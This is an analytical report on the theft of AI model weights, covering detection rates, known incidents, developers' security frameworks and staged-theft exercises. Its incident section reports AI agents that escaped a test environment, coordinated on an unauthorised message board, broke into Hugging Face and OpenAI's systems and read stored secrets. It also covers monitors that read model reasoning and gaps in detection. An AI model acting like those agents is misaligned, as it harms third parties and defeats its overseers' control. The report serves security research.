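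Monitoring varies by developer. Weights may be easier to monitor than DevLAN was, because they are a small number of very large files that few people need to copy out of the system where they run. Research networks could be harder to monitor because, like DevLAN, they serve people who need to work quickly and share freely, and a security team may have trouble imposing the main office network's rules on them. The CIA's experience suggests that a developer should check monitoring separately on every system that can reach the weights, since an organisation can monitor one network well and another hardly at all.

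Several of these victims discovered their losses only through events outside their own organisations. WikiLeaks published the CIA's tools, and Chimera exposed itself by attacking another company. A theft of weights could come to light in either way. The Microsoft case is less comparable, because Storm-0558 could use its key only by logging in to Microsoft's service, where a customer could see the activity, whereas someone who has stolen weights does not need to access the developer's systems again. The Allies also had to act on the messages they read, and every convoy they rerouted gave the Germans another chance to become suspicious. An intelligence service that used stolen weights only for analysis at home would run much less risk of exposure.

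A weight thief may need less of such caution. The Germans could have changed their cipher, and Microsoft did cancel the key, after which Storm-0558 turned to phishing (tricking people into giving up their logins). The value of both secrets depended on the victim not knowing they were compromised. A stolen model keeps working after its owner finds out, so the thief needs secrecy mainly to keep a way in for the next model. A thief who wants only one model can be careless once the copy is complete, and the developer is more likely to hear about that theft than about one by a spy who plans to return.

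## Known security incidents at AI developers

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that outsiders stole the weights of a closed frontier model, one whose developer keeps the weights secret. In the known incidents at leading developers, intruders and insiders obtained other things, such as research documents, stored credentials or the use of a model. These cases give some idea of how developers discover losses and how soon the public hears about them.

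| Incident | What the intruder or insider obtained | Who discovered it | Time before discovery | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of AI designs | OpenAI, apparently | Unknown | July 2024 |
| Google's documents, 2022–2023 | More than 2,000 pages on AI technology | Google | About 19 months after the first copying | March 2024 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | Bloomberg, apparently | Two weeks | 21 April 2026 |
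| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal data and credentials | Hugging Face | Five days at most | 16 July 2026 (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | 956 stored secrets | OpenAI | Up to six days, after missed signs since May | By 26 August 2026 |

### Stolen know-how at OpenAI and Google

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of its AI. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no data about users or partners, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*.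 One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned the board about the danger from adversaries, according to The Daily Beast.

The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, 15 months after OpenAI told its staff about it at a meeting. A count of OpenAI's publicly known intrusions made in June 2024 would have missed it.

Google was slow to notice a theft by Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account (Help Net Security, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*). In December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him about three months later (Information Age). In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department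 of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*).

According to the indictment, Google learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a start-up at an investors' conference in Beijing. It then searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads, which had begun about 19 months earlier. Unlike Microsoft and most victims of BRICKSTORM, Google had kept its records long enough to trace them. But it had not noticed the uploads at the time, even though the files went to an account on its own cloud service.

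Both cases involved know-how, which is easier to steal than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but research methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief can learn some of them from a screen or a chat. The experts they consulted considered it highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states, to use human spying and exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures.

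There are known thefts of know-how from AI developers but no known thefts of weights. One would expect this pattern if weights were harder to steal, but also if the only people able to steal them were good at avoiding notice.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. A small group in a private online forum gained access the same day. The group had used the model regularly for two weeks by the time Bloomberg reported on it, though apparently not for hacking (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access at the time of Bloomberg's report, according to Fortune (2026).

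According to The Next Web, Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a supplier and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The reply suggests that Anthropic learned about the group from Bloomberg, although it may have known earlier. Bloomberg had learned about the group from someone familiar with it, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. A group that told nobody might have kept its access for much longer.

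Nobody has reported that the group copied any weights. Unlike a weight thief, its members had to return to the model each time they used it, so Anthropic or its supplier had two weeks to notice their activity. However, two weeks is no longer than the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases from 2025, and a contractor's access is harder to recognise as an intrusion than a stranger's.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this incident and two others at Anthropic as evidence of low baseline security. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos before Anthropic meant to announce it, and later that month the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. These lapses are a poor basis for ranking Anthropic below its competitors. Outsiders can easily find material on the public internet, whereas a developer with worse security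 could have suffered only thefts that nobody noticed.

### How OpenAI missed its own agents

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do so. OpenAI gives the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds the alarm in June:

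- **Late May:** an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents accessing the internet when they were not supposed to.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced the activity to agents and decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents had caused an outage. The people leading the response did not know about the message board.
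- **11–13 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–20 July:** another alarm went off at OpenAI, whose investigators then connected the agents to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It evidently did not know that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts the delay from the weekend of the attack, but for most of those ten days OpenAI was unaware of its agents' role.

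OpenAI had logs, alarms and at least one team that had seen the behaviour directly, but nobody put the observations together and understood how serious they were. The detection probability, *d*, therefore depends both on how much a company records and on how staff interpret and pass on what they see. The alarm of 27 June resembles the false alarms in the experiments by Rosoff, Cui and John, because staff looked into it and saw no reason to stop.

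It is hard to say whether a human thief would be easier or harder to notice than these agents. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board. A careful spy would leave far fewer traces. But OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability, so its staff expected some strange activity, and the agents' environment had weaker safeguards than the company's public products. Strange activity would be easier to notice if someone were copying weights from a production system.

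OpenAI was not running its best monitors on these tests. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and OpenAI found that their current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors would also be of little use against a human thief, who leaves no written reasoning.

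Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system that sorts through security data flagged the intrusion, and how other AI agents reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. If such tools spread, they may raise *d* at AI developers too, though attackers will presumably use AI to hide better.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and moved through its research network from 13 to 19 July. They gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the day the agents gained administrator access, so the company caught the most serious stage quickly but had missed several earlier ones. OpenAI has not reported that any model weights left its systems.

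In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. If the companies found these cases by searching old records, the number of known incidents rose partly because people were looking harder.

### Weights that appeared online

Some losses of model weights become known because the weights appear in public. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. People noticed that its answers resembled those of a model by Mistral, a French developer, and within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Intruders also stole the weights of an image generator from NovelAI, a small company that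 sells access to it, and hobbyists built many other models from them.

Outsiders stole NovelAI's closed weights, though these were not the weights of a frontier language model. Meta and Mistral had given copies of their weights to people outside the company, and recipients leaked them. All three incidents became public because someone put the weights online. If the person who leaked Mistral's model had kept it for private use, Mistral might never have known.

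These leaks are a very unrepresentative sample of possible weight thefts because they involve people who wanted to share a model, which a state or a commercial rival would have no reason to do. A developer that prepared for thefts like these would concentrate on people with legitimate copies and learn little about intruders.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can also send a very large number of questions to a developer's model and train on the replies. This gives the rival an imitation of the model without access to its weights.

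On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and accused them of extracting billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024 (MeriTalk). The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies consider distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy (CyberScoop). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they also believe the Chinese government probably knew. China's embassy had dismissed a similar accusation by the White House in April as "pure slander" (PC Gamer).

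Every question in a distillation campaign passes through the servers of the developer or of a company that serves the model on its behalf, so distillation is far easier to document than the copying of a file. The agencies could list which model each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Developers can detect only some distillation. The companies used proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and a developer has to distinguish their questions from those of ordinary heavy users. The billions of tokens include only those that investigators could attribute to the companies, so the true total is probably higher.

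### Whether visible losses distract from hidden ones

If developers divide their attention according to known losses, they will give too much to distillation. Suppose distillation costs a developer $50 million a year, and weight theft costs it an average of $60 million (a 6% yearly chance of losing $1 billion). The developer discovers 90% of its distillation losses but only 10% of its theft losses. Its known losses then average $45 million a year from distillation and $6 million from theft. A budget divided in the same proportion would devote 88% to distillation, although theft costs more.

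Money spent on limiting distillation would do little against theft. A developer can limit distillation by checking who its customers are, capping their queries and closing suspicious accounts, but these measures don't stop an intruder who copies the weights from inside the network.

There is weak evidence of such a distraction. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI companies, testified to a committee of the US Congress about AI security. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), has a section on distillation but none on weight theft. However, the hearing was mainly about protecting infrastructure such as water and energy systems from AI-assisted attacks, so one would expect him to emphasise whatever gives attackers capable models. Stolen weights would do that too, but anyone can already download distilled models.

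A visible loss can also draw attention to undetected ones. After its agents' break-ins, OpenAI announced that it would further restrict access to model weights, although it had reported no theft of weights. Evidence of distillation could have a similar effect, since a company that covertly sends a model millions of questions presumably wants that model very much. An executive who reads the agencies' warning might reasonably raise their estimate of the probability of theft, *p*. Nothing published so far makes clear whether executives draw that inference or simply ask for better account checks.

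### What the clean record is worth

The public learns of a theft only if the victim discovers it and somebody discloses it. Companies do not always disclose intrusions themselves, as the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI shows. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats privately, so several companies could know about a theft without the public knowing. New laws on incident reporting may reduce this problem.

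Suppose three developers have each gone four years without a publicly known theft. As in the earlier Bayesian example, the yearly probability of theft is either 2% or 30%, and both are equally likely at the start. If every theft became public, these twelve company-years would reduce the probability of the 30% hypothesis from 50% to about 2%. If the victims discovered half of all thefts and half of those discoveries became public, it would fall to 29%. If they discovered a tenth and half of those became public, it would fall to 46%.

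Nearly all thefts by people who post what they take become known, so the public record is good evidence that such thefts are infrequent. It is moderate evidence against frequent thefts by ordinary criminals, who might demand a ransom or try to sell the weights. It provides very little information about thefts by intelligence services. A developer can learn slightly more from its own record, which includes any thefts it has kept quiet.

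According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a report by the security firm CrowdStrike describes five groups linked to China as targeting AI and technology companies. This is weak evidence about attempts on model weights, because it is a second-hand account of a security vendor's findings and covers technology companies in general. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier developers at roughly SL3, which RAND does not expect to stop a state. If both are right, theft by a state is quite possible, but neither shows that a theft has happened.

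### Reasons to think the record is accurate

There may be few known thefts because most thieves could not make money from stolen weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee allows for an exception if the model was not yet public and performed unusually well for its price. Chinese companies are better placed, but they are short of chips too. Lawfare cites a Chinese technology blogger who attributes the lack of image and video abilities in DeepSeek's V4 model to "constraints on computing power and cash".

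This is a good reason to expect few commercial thefts, but an intelligence service could use a stolen model without having any customers. The most dangerous models may also fall under Banerjee's exception, since developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

Distillation gives rivals an alternative to stealing weights, and the White House described it in April 2026 as a way to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was only about three to six months behind the best models. A company that can get this close by querying a rival's model has less reason to attempt a break-in, which is difficult and might cause a diplomatic crisis if discovered.

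But distillation works only on models that a rival can query. It can't copy a model that the developer keeps for internal use, and a rival would first need to get access to a model like Mythos Preview. The argument also weakens as developers get better at blocking distillation, because rivals who can no longer imitate American models cheaply have more reason to steal the weights. Reducing distillation, which is visible, could therefore increase theft that goes undetected.

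Intelligence agencies might also have warned the victims. American agencies watch Chinese AI companies closely enough to accuse six of them by name, and the White House has promised to share information about distillation with American developers. If a Chinese company were running a stolen copy of GPT or Claude, an American agency might well find out. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of discovering a theft by itself, and an agency independently has a 30% chance of discovering it and warning the developer. The combined chance of discovery, *d*, is then 37%. In the earlier example, five years without a discovered theft would lower the developer's probability of the high-risk hypothesis to 37% instead of 46%.

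This is a real improvement, though it depends heavily on the 30% figure, which is only an illustration. The warnings about distillation are weak evidence that agencies can discover what developers miss, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained about it publicly months before the September warning. An agency that learned of a weight theft through a spy or an intercepted message might also keep quiet to protect its source, as the Allies did with Enigma. If it did warn the developer, it might ask the developer to say nothing, and the theft would still be missing from the public record.

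## What AI developers' security decisions show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework stating how much protection their models need. These frameworks, and the reasons the companies gave for revising them, offer some evidence on whether security stays low because thefts go undetected or for some other reason.

### Which attackers the developers expect to stop

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's SLs. It protects its strongest models at ASL-3. On its public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that it cannot guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers.

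In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security at about RAND's SL4, which should stop most state operations, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon or could automate AI research. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry. For the biological case, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects and thorough monitoring of its own work, without naming a RAND level.

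OpenAI does not say how capable an attacker it expects to stop. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the controls it requires for models with "High" capabilities and says they should protect against "external and internal adversaries". The security section of its *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about weights, saying that OpenAI encrypts them and that staff need approval from several people to access them. An auditor could check whether these controls exist, but not whether they are strong enough to stop the attackers OpenAI has in mind.

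Google DeepMind ties its security commitments to RAND's scale. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company now sets "Security Level 2+" for models that people might misuse, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

### How outsiders rate them

There are few outside estimates of developers' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 but notes that some measures at Anthropic come closer to SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run and limits how fast data can leave, although it enforces that limit in its network and SL4 would require enforcement in hardware. Less is public about OpenAI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use their own scale, which covers research methods, and say only that most frontier developers may already have the measures in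 its two lowest levels.

These estimates depend heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive developer could look weaker than it is. A company's own label can also be misleading, because a developer could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3. SL3 should withstand insiders, but since May 2025 ASL-3 has not covered sophisticated ones.

### What the developers tightened, narrowed and postponed

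| Date | Developer | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation | These models were not yet dangerous enough |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended a security level for each capability threshold | To show where preventing theft matters most |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them | Its own safeguards would then reduce risk less |
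| May 2025 | Anthropic | Removed sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 | They add little to the risks ASL-3 addresses |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Put ASL-3 into effect | Its models were getting close to the threshold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from its advice to the industry | Acting alone might make the world less safe |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Raised security for misuse risks to Level 2+ | To cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |
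| May 2026 | Anthropic | Postponed a study of extreme security from 15 May to 30 September | General improvements needed the same resources |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Tightened its research security and weight protection | A model's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident |

Anthropic's May 2025 change to its ASL-3 security standard is the clearest case of a developer narrowing a promise about weight theft. The only insiders the standard had previously excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but it excluded all sophisticated insiders, including those working for themselves.

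Anthropic gave two reasons in its changelog. First, the biological danger that ASL-3 addresses arises when many people can use a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's refusals) was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to this danger. Second, the other danger that called for ASL-3 was sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

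Anthropic's argument about biological weapons has a gap, because a single insider could steal and publish the weights. If 20 employees could steal them and each had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 10%. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on its staff being very trustworthy or on thieves keeping the weights to themselves. A spy probably would keep them, which supports Anthropic's point about mass misuse, but the spy's employer would still have the model.

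Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. The timing is compatible with the company narrowing the standard because it could not otherwise meet it in time, though Anthropic did not give this reason in the changelog. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the protections before any of its models required ASL-3.

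The 2026 rewrite was a bigger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay only if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, though it says it may also pause in other circumstances.

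OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, pointed out that the company had not yet specified those controls. In August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that its model Astra had Critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause in any work on Astra that did not meet them. Work that met them could continue, so OpenAI kept its commitment to halt development only if the new controls count as the ones its framework required it to specify.

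### What strict security costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many other tasks stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that a large training run restarted on 28 August.

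Some of the cost is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so it would spend roughly $20 million on monitoring for every $100 million of computing monitored. Most of this effort went into containing OpenAI's own models, but several measures, such as isolated networks and better security logs, would also hinder a human thief.

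At higher levels, security also changes how people live and work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures for protecting research methods:

- **Level 3:** staff cannot use their own devices or removable drives for research, and the company carries out spot checks.
- **Level 4:** staff report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, work remotely only from approved places and go through a screening when they leave secure rooms. They cannot use AI coding assistants that run on outside systems.
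- **Level 5:** research takes place only in isolated facilities, which may need living quarters on site. Staff need government-style vetting, and nobody may work in more than one of the most secret areas.

Weights would need fewer restrictions of this kind, because they are easier to confine than research methods.

A developer can see these costs only by trying the measures. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to build a small-scale version of its workplace under extreme security, partly to find out how much productivity would suffer. In May 2026, after initial discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This shows that a developer can misjudge the cost of security as well as the danger of theft, though it doesn't prove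 the earlier doubts wrong, because running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research that way. Trials like these help correct misjudgements of cost that the hot stove effect would otherwise preserve.

### Four explanations for the gap

If developers are at SL3 and the danger warrants SL4, there are at least four possible reasons. They may underestimate the risk because they never discovered some thefts. Competition may make strict security too expensive for any one company, especially when outsiders bear much of the harm. The measures may take years to build. Or the developers may have judged correctly that more security is not worth its cost to them.

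| Explanation | After a visible incident | In quiet years | As models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased learning | Security rises, mainly against the same kind of attack | Security falls or lags behind | Security rises but remains too low |
| Competition and harm to outsiders | Security rises if customers or regulators react | Security depends on what rivals do | Security rises if rivals' does too |
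| Long lead times | Work speeds up and protection follows later | Security keeps rising on schedule | Security falls behind, then catches up |
| Sound judgement | Security rises if the incident was informative | Security falls slightly, if at all | Security rises |

### Decisions after visible incidents

OpenAI tightened security immediately after a visible failure, the Hugging Face incident. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any task in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. The company learned of the incident in July and became concerned about Astra's abilities only in August, so that concern cannot explain the pause.

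The later measures have two possible causes, the incident and the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI announced stronger weight protection and encryption on 7 August, 17 days after it disclosed the incident, and gave Astra's abilities as the reason. Its framework already required stricter security for a model with those abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also links the slowdown to the framework. But on 18 August OpenAI named both the incident and Astra as causes, and nobody outside the company can tell how thorough the changes would have been without the incident.

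Even the first response is compatible with sound judgement. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and a careful company would act on an incident showing that other work needed monitoring too. Biased learning would also mean that OpenAI had previously felt safe because it had not noticed earlier failures. The warning signs of May and June 2026 partly support this, although staff saw those signs and misjudged them rather than missing them.

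A response to the theft that Google detected is hard to find in its framework. The company learned in December 2023 that Linwei Ding had copied its documents. It published the first version of the framework in May 2024, added security levels in February 2025, and issued another version in September 2025. It added the extra measures against insiders for misuse risks only in April 2026, more than two years after it discovered the theft. Google may have tightened its actual security much sooner, since a framework sets a standard and does not record everything a company does.

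### Decisions in quiet periods

Between 2024 and mid-2026, when no theft of a closed frontier model's weights became public, developers weakened some commitments and strengthened others. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, and OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills in April 2025 because it preferred continuous testing. But Anthropic also put ASL-3 into effect, and Google DeepMind raised its standards twice. This is evidence against a simple version of biased learning, in which developers become complacent and security declines whenever no theft becomes public.

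The closest example of a developer dropping a precaution for lack of results is an extra check Anthropic ran on training data. It looked for data that conflicted with the principles Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow. The company stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. When the company later repeated the check on a sample, it again found nothing.

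This may well have been the right decision, because Anthropic had other reviews to compare the results with. But if all the reviews miss the same problem, their agreement is weak evidence that there is none. The case shows that a developer will drop a precaution that has found nothing, but the check had nothing to do with theft, and a developer might treat its defences against spies differently.

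Other plans suggest that Anthropic's security staff do not treat the absence of detected theft as proof of security. By January 2027 the company aims to keep central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for signs of intruders and suspicious insiders. It would have much less reason to do this if it believed it would already have noticed any theft. The goal is weaker evidence of what the executives who allocate money and staff believe, though they presumably approved it.

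### Security and model capability

The most consistent pattern in these documents is that developers tie security to capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its earlier versions as if–then rules that required stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, once a model passed a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model with added protections, including encryption of its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

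Raising security as models become more capable suggests that developers understand the stakes, since a thief gains more from a more capable model. It does not show that they have a realistic idea of how likely theft is, because developers who mistook detected thefts for all thefts would also raise security. In the earlier spending example, a tenfold increase in the loss from a theft added $33 million to both the right budget and the budget of a decision-maker who made this mistake, so the shortfall stayed the same.

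Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework describe safeguards at length but do not estimate the yearly chance of a theft or the chance of noticing one. A company could have good reasons to keep such estimates secret, as they might help an attacker. Without them, however, outsiders cannot check whether a decision to accept some risk was sound.

### What the documents say about competition

Competition has the most direct support, because two companies wrote it into their rules. Anthropic says it rewrote its rules in 2026 in response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. OpenAI's rules let it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the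 rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

A two-week pause uses up about 15% of a developer's lead over a rival if that lead is three months, the low end of DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag. Anthropic says that work on its safety goals sometimes conflicts with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes target dates partly to put pressure on itself.

Anthropic's leaders recommend SL4 to the whole industry but decline to promise it alone. This is a different failing from under-securing, because they have not overlooked the case for SL4. A law that bound every developer could change their decision, while a better estimate of the probability of theft might not.

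Anthropic's recommendation, however, concerns capabilities that models may not have yet, so it is not an admission that current security is too low. Companies also have an interest in blaming competition, because it makes a weaker promise sound unavoidable. An executive who privately thought theft unlikely would find this argument especially easy to accept, but the published policy would look the same whether or not the executive held that view.

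### Whether developers started too late

Some protections take a long time to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that isolated facilities need specialised construction and accreditation, possibly with government help, which can take years. Staff vetting and separate supply chains are also slow to establish. By contrast, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, when many of the measures were already in place, and activated the standard seven months later.

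Lead times for security work could leave a gap in protection at Anthropic. In October 2026, the company considered it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest programme of security improvements has a target of July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the items by then. If the most optimistic forecast of capability is right, the models will arrive some months before the planned protection.

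Lead times cannot explain why a company started when it did. If a secure facility takes three years to build and the company needs it in early 2027, construction should have begun in early 2024. RAND published its scale that year, so a developer could reasonably have been unsure what to build. Delays since then are harder to explain without money, competition or a judgement that the danger was remote. Anthropic postponed its study of extreme security because it believed the same resources would do more good if spent on general improvements. That choice may have been sensible, but a company that gave security more resources might not have had to make it.

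### Whether more security would be worth it

Specialists disagree about whether higher levels of security are worth the expense and disruption. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that defending against capable attackers required strong protection and that this was very expensive, but they differed on whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption. *The Checklist*, an essay on AI safety requirements, predicted that early AI capable of transforming society would need defences against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. One reader objected that this would be too weak because states would want such a model so much.

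A developer that stops at SL3 might therefore be making a defensible decision, but the decision is sound only if the developer allowed for undetected theft, and the frameworks do not show whether it did. None of the stated reasons for narrowing or postponing a security measure was that nobody had stolen any weights, although executives influenced by the absence of known thefts might not write that down or even realise it.

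The size of the gap cannot reveal its cause either. In the spending model, let *L* now be the total harm from a theft to everyone, *b* the share of it that the developer bears, and *c* the full cost to the developer of each dollar it spends on security, including lost research time. Suppose outsiders recommend a budget that counts all the harm and only the direct cost, while a developer that takes detected thefts for all thefts considers only its own losses. Its budget will fall short of the recommendation by

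$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{d\,b}\right)$$

If each $10 million of security spending halves the risk of theft, a developer that discovers only one theft in eight will spend $30 million too little by this standard, even if it bears all the harm and has no hidden costs. The gap will also be $30 million for a developer that knows the true risk but bears only an eighth of the harm, and for one that knows the risk and bears all the harm but loses $7 of research for every dollar it spends on security. A developer that discovered half of all thefts, bore half the harm and lost $1 of research per dollar of security would have the same gap, with each factor accounting for $10 million. Only the $10 million due to undiscovered thefts would be under-securing.

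## Tests, traps and reporting rules that reveal unseen failures

The number of known thefts depends on both the probability of theft and the probability of noticing one, so neither can be worked out from that number alone. But a developer can measure the second directly with a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers imitate thieves and copy data, or a harmless stand-in for it, while the defenders go about their normal work. Unlike real thefts, the staged ones can all be counted, so the share that the defenders notice is an estimate of the detection probability, *d*.

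### Estimating *d* from staged thefts

Suppose testers stage ten thefts and the defenders notice three. The estimate of *d* is then 0.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.65. If *d* were 0.07, the defenders would have had about a 3% chance of noticing three or more thefts, and if it were 0.65, they would have had about a 3% chance of noticing three or fewer.

Even this rough estimate is useful. In the earlier Bayesian example, five years without a detected theft lowered the probability of the high-risk hypothesis from 50% to 16%, assuming the developer detected every theft. If *d* is 0.3, the same record lowers it only to 39%, and across the whole interval for *d* the resulting probability ranges from 27% to 48%. More tests would narrow the interval. If the defenders noticed 30 of 100 staged thefts, it would run from 0.21 to 0.40.

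The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent. Ten copies taken through the same gap in the defences are closer to one test than to ten. A test that ends after a week measures only the chance of discovery within that week. Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as noticing, because defenders may find an intruder without realising that data has been taken.

### What government and bank exercises found

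The exercise most like a staged weight theft took place at the US Department of the Interior. *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (Interior Department OIG, 2024) describes how the department's inspector general spent a week copying invented personal records out of a cloud system. In more than 100 tests, the testers copied more than a gigabyte of data. The department's data loss prevention software blocked none of the tests, and its analysts recognised none as an attack. Even the last test, which the testers designed to set off the alarm, went unnoticed.

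These tests mainly show that the software could not recognise several well-known methods, because they all faced the same software on one system in one week. If they had been 100 independent thefts, they would have ruled out a *d* above about 3%. The department had never carried out the regular tests of these controls that federal standards require. Another defence on the network blocked all of the dozens of attempts to contact servers known to belong to attackers.

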